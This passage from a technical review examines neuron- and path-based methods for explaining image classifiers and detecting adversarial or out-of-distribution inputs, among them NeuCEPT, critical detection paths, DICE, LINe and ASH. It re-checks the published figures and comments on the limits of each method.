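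The explanations of individual images rest on expert judgement. Two experts helped with the 2018 study, both from a team that had won first place in two competitions for attacking image classifiers. One said that AEVis helped him find subtle causes quickly, but both had helped design the tool, and only one took part in the later case study. Nobody in either study reactivated the ear channel or switched off the eye channel to see whether the prediction would return to "panda". The account of the monkey's eye is plausible and much more specific than a list of channels, but without such a test it remains a hypothesis about the cause.

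*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that successful attacks lower the activation of neurons important for the true class and raise the activation of those important for the wrong one, while unsuccessful attacks lower the activation of all groups of neurons. The loss of the panda's ear and the appearance of the monkey's eye fit the pattern for successful attacks.

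Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding adversarial robustness via critical attacking route*, study the route along which adversarial noise spreads through a network. They report that constraining the neurons on this route, and the way noise passes between them, weakens the noise and makes the network more robust. A successful intervention is stronger evidence of the route's role than visual inspection, although constraining other influential neurons might also help. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) has the same aim but focuses on neurons that behave very differently for normal and adversarial images.

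Li and colleagues also found that images which stimulate the critical attacking neurons more strongly are easier to turn into adversarial examples. Strong activity on the route can thus indicate that an unaltered image is vulnerable, so a detector that flags this activity as an attack could raise false alarms.

### Several mechanisms behind one label

Comparing the datapaths of a panda and a monkey assumes that each class has a typical datapath. Liu and colleagues had already seen that a class's datapath depends on the photographs used. The datapath for a picture of a panda's face contained no channel for the animal's black-and-white body, but the datapath for a mixed set of panda photographs did. Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) examine such differences directly in *NeuCEPT*. For example, they ask whether the classifier Inception-v3 uses the same mechanism to label a photograph of a single fish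 and a photograph of a shoal as "goldfish".

NeuCEPT selects one set of critical neurons for the whole class. In each layer, it looks for the neurons whose activations carry the most information about the next layer's critical neurons, and so ultimately about the output for the class. It then clusters the images by these neurons' activations and treats each cluster as a mechanism. Two mechanisms can therefore involve the same neurons with different activations, whereas NPC's clusters differ in which neurons are critical.

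For the class "goldfish", Vu and colleagues used four clusters. One contained photographs of single fish and another shoals. One neuron was active for one of these two clusters and inactive for the other. It wasn't among the neurons most active for the class as a whole, so a method that ranks neurons by average activation would miss it. The class "bee" had a similar division between close views of a bee and pictures dominated by flowers.

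### What the precision guarantee covers

NeuCEPT guarantees that, on average, at least a fraction p of the neurons it selects are critical. The guarantee relies on the Markov blanket of the output, which is the smallest set of neurons in a layer whose activations, once known, make the rest of the layer uninformative about the output. Vu and colleagues prove that their layer-by-layer definition of critical neurons always includes this set. Any neuron correctly identified as part of the Markov blanket is therefore also critical under that definition.

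The set is found with an existing statistical method called Model-X knockoffs. It creates an artificial copy of each neuron's activations that has the same correlations with the other neurons but no additional information about the output. Each neuron's importance score is then compared with its copy's. An irrelevant neuron is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of copies that score higher than their neurons indicates how many of the neurons that score higher than their copies are irrelevant. For example, if 40 neurons outscore their copies by at least some margin and 3 copies outscore their neurons by at least the same margin, the estimated share of irrelevant neurons among the 40 is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The method uses the smallest margin that keeps this estimate within the limit of 1 − p.

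The guarantee does not limit how many critical neurons the method misses. It also assumes that the Markov blanket is unique and that the joint distribution of the activations is known, although Vu and colleagues have to estimate that distribution from data. Uniqueness is doubtful in a redundant network, because if two neurons always carry the same information, either could belong to the blanket. The two deer-head channels of Cao and colleagues may come close to this. The chosen precision was between 0.9 and 0.98 for LeNet but lower for larger networks, at 0.6 for Inception-v3 and as low as 0.4 for some layers of a VGG network. At 0.6, up to 40% of the selected neurons could be wrong on average.

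More importantly, the guarantee covers only the neurons, not the mechanisms. The user chooses the number of clusters, and a clustering algorithm will divide the images into that many groups whether or not the network treats the groups differently.

For this reason, Vu and colleagues also tested NeuCEPT on networks whose mechanisms they had partly determined. They trained a LeNet to recognise the ten digits, then retrained it to say only whether a digit is even or odd. The retrained network probably still distinguishes the individual digits, so it should have five mechanisms for each label. The clusters for "even", based on the neurons NeuCEPT selected, matched the original digits best when there were five clusters. They matched less well in a LeNet trained on even and odd from the start. This comparison matters because images of the same digit look alike and might form clusters in any network.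 A similar test with animals and objects from CIFAR-10 also distinguished the two kinds of training, but did not indicate a clear number of mechanisms.

### What several normal routes mean for a detector

Detectors like the one by Qiu and colleagues compare each image with a single class path. Suppose half the images of a class use neurons {1, 2, 3} and the other half use {4, 5, 6}. The class path, which is the union of their paths, contains all six. An anomaly that uses {1, 2, 6} has a similarity of 1 because all its neurons are in the union, although no normal image combines them. If the detector compared it with each of the two sets separately, its highest similarity would be 2/3. Keeping only the neurons that most images use wouldn't help, because in this example there are none.

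Xie and colleagues' experiments show that the problem can occur in trained networks. In SADL-1, the average path similarity was 0.708 for two images from the same cluster, 0.381 for two images from different clusters of the same class, and 0.391 for two images from different classes. The last two averages were within 0.03 of each other in all five networks. A normal image that takes a less common path can therefore differ from its class's main path as much as an image of another class does.

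A single merged path also left out neurons on less common routes. For AlexNet with β = 0.9 and one cluster per class, masking the merged path changed only 50.9% of predictions, while masking all other neurons changed 37.6%. With ten clusters per class, the figures were 92.9% and 17.7%. VGG-16 on ImageNet showed no such improvement, so the number of useful routes seems to depend on the network and the data.

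The clusters are probably unequal in size, since the average similarity within a class in SADL-1 was 0.628, while four equally large clusters would give about 0.46. Most images of a class may therefore follow one main route. A detector whose threshold passes 95% of normal images could still reject every image on a route that only 3% of them follow, and its overall false-alarm rate would look acceptable.

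Modelling each route separately should reduce these errors, but it can't show whether a common route is reliable. Vu and colleagues applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its positive predictions were correct 60.6% of the time, but this share was 91.3% in one cluster of 180 images and 36.7% in another of 150. Heat maps of the important pixels in the second cluster highlighted the edges of the X-rays instead of the lungs. About 55 of those 150 predictions were still correct, so a detector that learns its class paths from correctly classified images would learn this route from them. It would then accept the other 95 or so, which were wrong, as normal.

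## Paths selected to detect anomalies

Most of the methods so far choose neurons for their part in the network's decision. Wang and colleagues looked for channels that preserve the prediction, while Qiu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute to it. Detection may not need this link to the decision. In a May 2025 preprint on anomaly detection, Zhao and colleagues chose neurons only by how well their activations separate anomalies from normal inputs.

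Zhao and colleagues call the result a critical detection path, to distinguish it from the "critical decision paths" of earlier work. They sort the earlier methods by use. They list gates, effective paths, NNSlicer and the backdoor detectors of Jiang and colleagues under anomaly detection, and the relevance-based paths of Xie and colleagues and the attacking routes of Li and colleagues under interpretation. This sorting reflects what each group did with its paths, so it is weak evidence of what the paths are suited for. Wang and colleagues offered their gates as an interpretation first and a detector second, and Zhao and colleagues themselves use relevance-based paths for detection in their experiments.

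### One neuron per layer

A critical detection path contains one neuron from each layer. In a convolutional layer, each channel counts as a neuron, and its activation is the average over all positions in the channel. The path therefore reduces an image to a short list of numbers, one per layer.

The definition of a "path" only requires its neurons to lie in successive layers. The method doesn't use the weights between them, so the weight connecting one neuron to the next may be close to zero. The neurons are therefore more like measuring points, one in each layer, than a route that a signal takes.

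Trying every path is impossible in practice, even with one neuron per layer, because the thirteen convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16 alone allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Zhao and colleagues therefore need a way to score a path and a way to search for better ones.

### A boundary around normal activations

To score a path, they first need to know which activations on it are normal. They use support vector domain description (SVDD), which learns from normal examples only. It fits the smallest sphere that encloses most of them:

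minimise R² + (1/(nν)) · Σ ξᵢ, with ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and every ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here xᵢ is the list of activations on the path for the i-th of n training images, a is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius. The slack ξᵢ allows an image to lie outside the sphere, with a penalty set by the constant ν, which is between 0 and 1. When ν is small, the penalty is high, so the sphere grows until it includes nearly every training image.

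A plain sphere would fit badly if a class has several typical patterns, as the photographs of single goldfish and of shoals did. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel:

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/s²)

The kernel K is 1 for two identical lists of activations, 0.37 for lists at a distance of s, and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3s. The distance of a new image z from the centre then depends only on the sum Σ αᵢ · K(xᵢ, z). The weights αᵢ are zero except for the training images that define the boundary, called the support vectors. An image counts as normal if this sum is large enough, which means that the image lies close to some of the support vectors. The region of normal activations can therefore have several separate parts, so an image on a less common route doesn't have to resemble images on the main route to count as normal.

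### Searching by mutation

The search runs separately for each class:

1. Choose a random neuron in every layer.
2. Fit an SVDD boundary to the activations of the class's training images on these neurons.
3. Score a mixed set of anomalies and normal test images for the class. Set the threshold so that 95% of the normal images pass, and record the share of anomalies that fall below it.
4. Pick a layer at random, replace its neuron with another random one, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
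5. Keep the new path if it catches more anomalies than the old one. Otherwise go back to the old path.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat up to 5,000 times. If the search picks the same layer twice in a row, it skips the second attempt.

The search keeps only one candidate at a time and never combines two, so it is closer to simple hill climbing than to genetic evolution, as Zhao and colleagues describe it. It can miss a pair of neurons that separate anomalies only in combination, because the first of them would have to improve the score alone. It also can't try every replacement. With 5,000 mutations spread over 16 layers, each layer gets about 310 attempts, fewer than the 512 channels in each of six layers of a standard VGG-16. Even so, the detection rates levelled off within 5,000 mutations on every network, probably because many different neurons are about equally good.

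In the toy network, the search chooses among four paths, each combining a1 or a2 with b1 or b2. Suppose the normal inputs are (t, t) with t between 1 and 3. The table gives each path's activations, omitting y, which all four paths share.

| Path | Normal inputs | Unusual input (4/3, 0) | Distance to the nearest normal input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1→b1 | (t, 2t) | (4/3, 4/3) | 0.75 |
| a2→b1 | (t, 2t) | (0, 4/3) | 1.20 |
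| a1→b2 | (t, 0) | (4/3, 8/3) | 2.67 |
| a2→b2 | (t, 0) | (0, 8/3) | 2.85 |

The pair a2→b2 is the safest choice for detection because it has the largest distance, so the boundary can be looser and still exclude the unusual input. But the pair doesn't explain how the network computes its output. For normal inputs, b2 is inactive and adds nothing to y. For the unusual input, a2 is zero and passes nothing to b2. The pair does happen to mark what is odd about this input, a missing second value and an active b2, but the search doesn't require that. It can select any neuron whose activation differs, whether or not that neuron affects the output.

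### Combining 21 paths

Because the search is random, Zhao and colleagues run it 21 times per class and keep all 21 paths. For a new image, the detector computes a score on each path for the class that the network predicts. It rescales the scores to a common range and compares each with the threshold for its path. A score above the threshold counts as a vote for "normal", and one below it as a vote for "anomaly".

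The final score is the median of the scores on the majority side. If the vote is unanimous, the final score is instead the highest of the scores for a normal image and the lowest for an anomalous one. A second threshold for the class turns the final score into a decision and again lets 95% of the normal test images pass.

The rule widens the gap between the final scores of borderline cases. Suppose there are five paths, each with a threshold of 0.4, and the scores are 0.7, 0.6, 0.41, 0.3 and 0.2. Three scores are above the threshold, so the final score is their median, 0.6. If the middle score drops from 0.41 to 0.39, three scores are below the threshold, and the final score falls to their median, 0.3.

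Going from one path to three improved the results considerably for most anomalies, and further paths added less. The vote helped more against PGD, which repeats small steps much as BIM does, than against the single-step FGSM attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to how much the paths agree. On the digit network, the scores from the ten best paths correlated less strongly for PGD images than for FGSM images, so each path detected some PGD images that others missed.

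Having many different paths for the same class thus helps a detector, but it would be a problem for an explanation. If 21 searches find 21 different paths, a reader has no reason to take any one of them as the way the network recognises the class.

### Results against general detectors

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on five networks: LeNet on handwritten digits, and VGG-16 and a ResNet on both CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They used five attacks on each network, for 25 adversarial settings. They count their detector as best in 11 settings and second in 8, but by their published AUROC figures it is second in 9. By the same figures, it is first in 14 settings and second in 8 if we exclude a variant of the same detector that they included as a competitor.

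The method's main strength is consistency, since its AUROC never fell below 0.908. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image, did better in several settings, but its AUROC was only 0.270 for PGD on the house-number ResNet. Zhao and colleagues write that their method is not far behind where another wins, which is too generous. For DeepFool on the same ResNet, their detection rate at 95% was 58.6%, compared with 98.3% for feature squeezing.

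The results for out-of-distribution images are stronger. The searched paths had the highest detection rate, or tied for it, in all 18 settings, and averaged 98.5%. The closest competing method was usually the same group's earlier detector, which uses the outputs of two layers. For the VGG-16 trained on house numbers, the searched paths detected 99.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 90.2% for the earlier detector.

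The new detector caught every noise and fooling image in 14 of 15 settings and 98.8% of them in the other. This is a modest achievement, because another method, based on the output of an early layer, caught all of them in all 15.

### Nonsense images with a normal path

Zhao and colleagues also ran Qiu and colleagues' similarity score on the same networks and anomalies. It caught between 0.04% and 8.47% of fooling images, depending on the network. Flagging images at random, with the same number of false alarms, would catch 5%. On four of the five networks, the score did worse than that, and its AUROC was below 0.5.

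Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the extraction starting from the predicted class. When the network is as confident about a nonsense image as about a real one, tracing back from that class leads to much the same neurons for both.

A second cause may be that the path does not record how strongly each neuron responds. The method selects connections that supply a given fraction of a neuron's value, so multiplying every activation by 100 leaves the path unchanged, ignoring biases. In the toy network, the inputs (2, 2) and (200, 200) have the same effective path, and both score a perfect similarity of 1. A boundary around normal activations would flag (200, 200). Evolution selects fooling images by how strongly the network assigns them to one class, and these images may well produce activations of unusual size.

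The effective path may still describe the decision correctly despite this failure. If the network labels a meaningless pattern "cat" through the same neurons it uses for photographs of cats, then a path that reflects the computation should look like a normal cat path. It could correctly explain the label but show no sign of an anomaly. The similarity score detects adversarial photographs more easily than meaningless patterns, perhaps because the photographs still contain features of their original class.

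### Separating the path from the score

The searched paths differ from effective paths in both which neurons they contain and how the detector scores them. A comparison by Zhao and colleagues helps separate the effects of these two differences. They took the class paths from Qiu and colleagues' method, drew 21 random paths from each with one neuron per layer, and scored them with SVDD and the vote. They did the same with relevance-based class paths, which Xie and colleagues had not used for detection.

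For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the anomalies, scoring by path similarity reached an AUROC of 78.06%. Scoring by activation values on neurons from the same class paths raised it to 95.36%, and using the searched paths raised it to 97.82%. The change of score therefore accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement, and the path search accounts for the rest.

The search makes a larger difference to the detection rate at 95%. The new score raises this rate from 26.1% to 68.0%, about two thirds of the total improvement, and adding the search raises it to 90.7%. The search therefore cuts the share of missed anomalies from 32% to 9%, which matters a good deal in a working system.

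Averages over all the settings show how much depends on the kind of anomaly:

| Anomalies | Path similarity | Activations, neurons from effective paths | Activations, neurons from relevance-based paths | Activations, searched paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution (18 settings) | 61.4% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| FGSM and PGD (10 settings) | 47.7% | 80.5% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| JSMA, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool (15 settings) | 71.0% | 62.9% | 62.5% | 85.0% |
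| Fooling images (5 settings) | 2.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

*Average detection rate at 95%, calculated from the results of Zhao and colleagues*

The two middle columns are nearly identical. Qiu and colleagues measure contribution differently from Xie and colleagues, and the two methods' paths would support different explanations of the same image, but a detector that uses activation values works equally well with either. This suggests that the exact choice of neurons matters little for detection, provided there are 21 sets of them spread over all layers.

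However, path similarity did better than activation values on the three attacks that keep their changes to an image especially small, by 71.0% to 62.9%. Most of the difference comes from the ResNet trained on house numbers, where similarity caught 52.0% of the Carlini–Wagner images and activation values only 17.3%. A slight change to an image may alter which connections matter most without moving any channel's average far from its normal range, although Zhao and colleagues did not examine this case.

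To measure what the search adds, they also compared the best searched path with the best of the random paths from which the searches started. The searched path had a clearly higher AUROC for attacks and out-of-distribution images. For Gaussian and uniform noise, the two hardly differed on the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, so a random neuron in each layer is enough to recognise such images.

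This comparison uses single paths, but the finished detector combines 21. Since adding a second and third path helped so much, 21 random paths combined by the same vote might narrow the gap. Random draws from effective paths resemble this control, but they include only neurons that contributed to the class on some training image. Without a test of 21 fully random paths, it is unclear whether that restriction helps.

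### What the search learned from its anomalies

The search needs examples of anomalies in its mixed set, whereas effective paths and relevance-based paths require only normal images. For attacks, Zhao and colleagues used 200 images per class from each of the five attacks, or 400 for house numbers. All 25 adversarial results above therefore concern attacks that were also used to select the paths. For out-of-distribution images and noise, they selected the paths with pictures of clothing (for the digit network) or with TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The same collections serve as test anomalies in 5 of the 18 out-of-distribution settings.

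This overlap seems to matter little for out-of-distribution images. The VGG-16 detector for CIFAR-10 caught 98.2% of the TinyImageNet photographs and more than 99% of the images in two other photograph collections that were not used in the search. It caught fewer of the house-number images (90.7%), which look less like TinyImageNet.

For attacks, detection depends heavily on the overlap between those used in the search and those being detected. Zhao and colleagues also ran the search with FGSM as the only attack in the mixed set. The resulting paths detected 65.9% of the other four attacks on average, compared with 86.1% for paths selected using all five attacks and 64.8% for neurons drawn at random from effective paths.

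Selecting paths with FGSM helped detect PGD, which repeatedly takes similar steps. These paths caught 82.5% of PGD images, compared with 70.6% for the random draws. On JSMA, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, they caught 60.4%, slightly less than the 62.9% for random draws. Zhao and colleagues say that paths selected with FGSM generalise well to other attacks, but their figures support this only for PGD. The search evidently finds neurons that respond to the anomalies used to select them, much as the gate-based detector learned the attacks in its training data.

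They also tested paths selected with one kind of anomaly on the other kind, using the CIFAR-10 networks. Paths chosen with attacks detected out-of-distribution images and noise about as well as paths chosen for that purpose. Paths chosen with out-of-distribution images were slightly worse against most attacks and much worse in a few cases. They conclude that the choice of anomalies has no significant effect, but they base this on the AUROC, which can change little even when the detection rate changes a lot. For DeepFool on VGG-16, for example, selecting paths with FGSM alone lowered the AUROC only from 0.985 to 0.959, while the detection rate fell from 92.4% to 79.2%.

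The normal images raise a similar concern, because Zhao and colleagues took those in the mixed set from the test set and also used test images to set the detector's thresholds. After thousands of mutations, a path may fit peculiarities of those images, so the false-alarm rate on new images could exceed 5%. A path has few neurons, which limits how closely it can fit, but measuring the effect would require a third set of images, kept out of both selection and testing.

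None of the attackers knew about the detector, so the high detection rates apply only to attackers who aren't trying to evade it. An attacker who knew about it would have to keep at most 336 averages (21 paths through 16 layers) within their usual range. The SVDD score changes smoothly with the activations, so the attacker could include it directly in the optimisation that produces the adversarial image. Gan and colleagues tried such attacks on Ptolemy, but no one has tried them on this detector.

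The networks are also small, and all of them classify images into ten classes. Zhao and colleagues mention the restriction to images as a limitation and add that their way of choosing paths lacks a mathematical proof. They formatted the paper for an ACM journal, but it seems to have no peer-reviewed version. The University of Queensland's profile of one co-author, *Dr Naipeng Dong*, lists the group's earlier detector as a 2022 journal article but doesn't list this paper among her works up to 2026. The code is public, so others can check the results.

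### The cost of the search

Zhao and colleagues say earlier path methods are slow because they extract a path for every training image. Their tables don't show whether this criticism is right, partly because two of the totals are wrong. For LeNet, 5,740 seconds of search and 44 seconds of evaluation add up to 5,784 seconds, not the 5,514 in the table. For effective paths on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, 5.72 seconds for each of 50,000 training images comes to 286,000 seconds, or 3.3 days, which is ten times the printed total.

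The correction favours the new method, because its search on the same network took only 9,681 seconds, or 2.7 hours. But that search finds one path, and the detector needs 21 for each of ten classes. If every search takes equally long, all 210 would take about 23.5 days, roughly seven times as long as the effective paths. The comparison also overstates the time effective paths need, because Gan and colleagues found that class paths begin to saturate after about 100 images. Using 100 images from each class would take about an hour and a half.

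Once the search is finished, the new method is much faster than extracting effective paths. It needs only the activations from the normal forward pass and 21 SVDD scores. Checking all the adversarial images for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 took 71 seconds, while extracting a single effective path took almost six seconds. The search itself is slow, and the total time grows with the number of classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 21 paths per class would require 21,000 searches, or more than six years of computation at the same speed, though the searches are independent and could run in parallel.

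## Scoring unfamiliar inputs with a class's most important weights

A method can use much less computation than searching for detection paths if it works out in advance which weights matter most, removes the others, and runs every new input through what remains. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2022) does this with the weights of the last layer, and *LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) adds a separate selection for each class. Both methods are meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and neither extracts a path for the new input. They also leave every earlier layer whole, so they select a subnetwork but not a path from input to output.

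### Selecting weights by their average contribution

The last layer calculates the output for class c as f_c = Σ w_ic · h_i + b_c. Here h_i is the activation of neuron i in the layer below, called the penultimate layer, and w_ic is the weight from that neuron to the class. DICE measures a weight's contribution as activation times weight, averaged over the training data:

v_ic = w_ic · h̄_i

h̄_i is the neuron's average activation over the training images. DICE ranks the contributions, keeps the weights with the largest ones, and sets all other weights to zero. For a new input, the remaining weights give the outputs f′_c, and the detector combines these into an energy score:

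S = log Σ exp(f′_c), summed over all classes

A low energy score marks the input as an anomaly. Researchers had already used this score with the full network. Unlike the probability of the top class, it depends on the size of the outputs as well as the differences between them. Outputs of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as outputs of 2 and 0, but their energy scores are 10.13 and 2.13.

Suppose the penultimate layer has three neurons and there are two classes, A and B. The weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 for A, and −1, 2 and 0.5 for B. If the average activations in training are 2, 2 and 1, the contributions are 4, −2 and 0.5 for A, and −2, 4 and 0.5 for B. Keeping the top third leaves only the weight from the first neuron to A and the weight from the second neuron to B, so the third neuron no longer has any effect.

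| Input | Activations | Energy score, all weights | Energy score, top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, class A | (4, 0, 1) | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| Normal, class A, weaker response | (3, 0, 1) | 6.50 | 6.00 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 1, 0) | 1.69 | 2.69 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 1, 12) | 7.69 | 2.69 |

With all weights, the last input looks more normal than the second because it strongly activates a neuron that hardly matters for normal inputs. After pruning, both unfamiliar inputs score well below the normal ones.

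### Why pruning can narrow the scores

In the example, the scores of the two unfamiliar inputs differ by 6 with all weights and are identical after pruning. Sun and Li prove that pruning reduces the variance of the output on unfamiliar data, and argue that this makes unfamiliar data easier to separate from normal data. If the neurons vary independently, the variance of an output is Σ w_ic² · Var(h_i), so removing a weight subtracts its term from the sum. But if two contributions tend to offset each other, removing one can increase the variance. Pruning also lowers the scores of normal inputs if the removed weights contribute a lot to those scores, which is why DICE removes weights with small average contributions.

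The largest output usually dominates the energy score, so the variance of the outputs carries over to the score. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) found in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the largest output of a ResNet-50 made up, on average, 97.6% of the score for normal images and 92.3% for unfamiliar ones.

Reducing the spread of scores can improve detection even without selecting weights. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) replaces an input's largest penultimate activation with the average largest activation in the training data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. All inputs then have the same set of values and differ only in which neuron has which value. On ImageNet, this method (RAS) reduced the gap between the average scores of normal and unfamiliar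 images from 4.85 to 4.39. The AUROC still rose by about 0.03, because the standard deviation of the scores fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for normal images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for unfamiliar ones.

### Masks for each class and a cap on activations

LINe calculates a neuron's contribution to class l as |a_i · ∂f_l/∂a_i|, the absolute value of activation times gradient, and averages it over the training images of that class. Ahn and colleagues follow Khakzar and colleagues in describing this as an approximate Shapley value. They say it measures importance more accurately than the method in DICE.

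LINe's measure of contribution is similar to DICE's. The last layer is linear, so the gradient is the weight w_il, and LINe's contribution is |a_i · w_il|. DICE uses the same product, but keeps its sign and averages it over all the training data instead of one class. Ahn and colleagues also tried estimating the contribution with integrated gradients. The detection results were the same to two decimal places on all three datasets, as expected for a linear layer.

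For a new input, the full network first predicts a class, and the detector looks up the masks stored for that class. One mask switches off the neurons with the smallest contributions. Another removes weights, which are ranked by multiplying each weight by its neuron's contribution. The detector uses the resulting outputs only to calculate the energy score, so the original prediction and the network's accuracy do not change.

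LINe also clips activations, replacing any value above a threshold δ with δ. An earlier detector, ReAct, introduced clipping because unfamiliar images often produce a few very high activations. Ahn and colleagues give a further reason, which is that normal images activate most neurons in the penultimate layer, while unfamiliar images activate fewer. Clipping makes the score depend more on how many neurons are active and less on how strongly they respond. For example, if four neurons all have a weight of 1, activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give an output of 4, but with δ = 0.8 the outputs are 0.8 and 3.2.

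### Early results

Ahn and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and on DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. DenseNets are another kind of convolutional network, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The unfamiliar images included textures, scenes and house numbers.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top class | 33.1% | 51.3% | 19.9% |
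| Energy score, full network | 41.6% | 73.5% | 31.6% |
| ReAct (clipping) | 68.6% | 73.6% | 37.7% |
| DICE | 65.3% | 79.2% | 50.3% |
| DICE with clipping | 72.8% | 83.5% | 50.4% |
| LINe | 79.3% | 85.3% | 64.3% |

*Average detection rate at 95%, calculated from the results of Ahn and colleagues*

Both pruning methods did much better than the full network's energy score, and LINe had the best average on all three datasets. There were exceptions for some kinds of image. With the CIFAR-100 network, LINe caught only 11.5% of photographs of places, while the full network's energy score caught 20.8%.

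Most of LINe's improvement on ImageNet can be achieved without selecting neurons or weights. Clipping alone raised the detection rate from 41.6% to 64.6%, while pruning alone raised it to 55.1%. The ReAct result in the table is even higher, presumably because ReAct used a clipping threshold better suited to clipping alone.

The best ImageNet setting also removed only 10% of the neurons and 10% of the weights, so the "important" part was most of the layer. Removing 30% of the neurons lowered the detection rate to 74.6%, and removing 30% of the weights lowered it to 71.6%. None of the other 24 combinations that Ahn and colleagues tried exceeded 75.6%. On CIFAR-10, the amount of pruning hardly mattered. All 25 combinations, ranging from 10% to 90% removed, caught between 84.3% and 85.3% of the unfamiliar images.

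It is hard to tell from these results whether LINe ranks neurons correctly. Ahn and colleagues did not try removing random neurons or the ones with the highest contributions, so removing any small part of the layer might have helped. The selected neurons are also not always specific to a class. On CIFAR-10, 24.6% of neurons ranked in the top tenth for at least three of the ten classes, although there were enough neurons for each class to have a different tenth. In the ImageNet network, only 1.7% of neurons ranked in the top tenth for more than a fifth of the classes.

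### Why the filter need not describe the input

Effective paths also use the product of activation and weight, but compute it separately for each input. DICE and LINe average it over training data and use the average to filter weights. Nobody needs to inspect the selected weights, and they can describe a particular input poorly without making the detector worse.

Suppose the normal inputs to the toy network are (t, t), with t between 1 and 3 and averaging 2. Neuron b1 then contributes 4 to y on average and b2 contributes nothing, so DICE would keep b1 and remove b2. With a single output, the energy score is y. Removing b2 leaves the score of the normal input (2, 2) at 4 but lowers the score of the unusual input (4/3, 0) from 4 to 4/3, below the lowest normal score of 2.

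The filter detects this anomaly because it removes b2, which supplied two thirds of the unusual input's output. An explanation of that output would have to include b2. But if the filter kept b2, the unusual input would score 4 again and the detector would miss it.

Averaging can also cause false alarms. Suppose a weight contributes 10 to the output for one training image in a thousand and nothing for the others. Its average contribution is 0.01, so DICE would probably remove it, whereas a union of paths could keep it. If a normal image depends on such a weight, removing it could greatly reduce the network's output for that image and make the image look unfamiliar.

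The energy score also misses unusually strong responses. The toy input (200, 200), which path similarity missed too, would score 400 and count as extremely normal. Clipping would lower its score but still leave it among the highest.

### How pruning compares in 2026

Later tests have been less favourable to DICE. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) set up a common benchmark and compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Its unfamiliar images include "near" ones, whose content is similar to the training classes, and "far" ones, such as textures. Guglielmo and Masana used this benchmark and extended it to newer kinds of network. They tuned DICE and the other existing methods on separate unfamiliar images, while their own method has no settings to tune.

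| Network and training data | Energy score, full network | DICE | ASH-S | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| ResNet-18, 200 ImageNet classes | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.897 | 0.866 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 0.768 | 0.433 | 0.562 | 0.838 |
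| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 0.694 | 0.578 | 0.326 | 0.833 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.269 | 0.849 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.227 | 0.815 |

*Average AUROC*

DICE did worse than the plain energy score in seven of the eight cases. On ResNet-50, it caught 45.9% of unfamiliar images, compared with 49.5% for the plain score. It had caught 65.3% in the earlier comparison. The different test images probably explain part of this reversal, since pruning may help less when an unfamiliar image resembles the training classes and activates the same neurons. *Catalyst* (2026) still describes DICE among the existing detectors, but Kim and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Neither they nor Guglielmo and Masana tested LINe, so it is unclear how well it would perform on the newer benchmark.

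ASH-S prunes activations instead of weights. For each input, it keeps only the largest activations and amplifies them. This works well on ResNets trained on ImageNet but fails badly on ConvNeXt and on vision transformers such as ViT. *CORE* (2026) attributes the failures to ASH's assumption that activations are sparse, like those ReLU produces, whereas transformers spread activation across their neurons. The AUROC on ViT is 0.227, far below the chance level of 0.5, so the detector usually ranks an unfamiliar image as more normal than a familiar one, although *CORE* describes the results as close to chance.

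Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failure to how ASH-S amplifies activations. The amplification depends on the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. If the activations are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the method keeps two, the ratio is 10/8. If they are 5, 3, −4 and −4, the negative values cancel the positive ones and the ratio is zero. However, a version of ASH that prunes without amplifying did no better, with an AUROC of 0.223 on ViT and 0.169 on ConvNeXt-B, so the pruning must cause much of the failure.

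Pruning may not be needed even where ASH-S works. A later method, SCALE, amplifies all activations without pruning any. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.902 on ResNet-50, slightly above ASH-S's 0.895.

*Sparsity as a Key* (2026) looks for sparsity in features instead of weights. It trains a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that describes each activation pattern using a few features from a large learned set. It measures how far an input's features deviate from their usual structure. On ViT-B/16, this method caught 59.0% of unfamiliar images, the highest rate among the methods the paper compared.

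Kim and colleagues instead return to the contributions of a single input. They add up the positive contributions to the largest output (C_p) and the sizes of the negative ones (C_n), and calculate the negative share:

A = C_n / (C_p + C_n)

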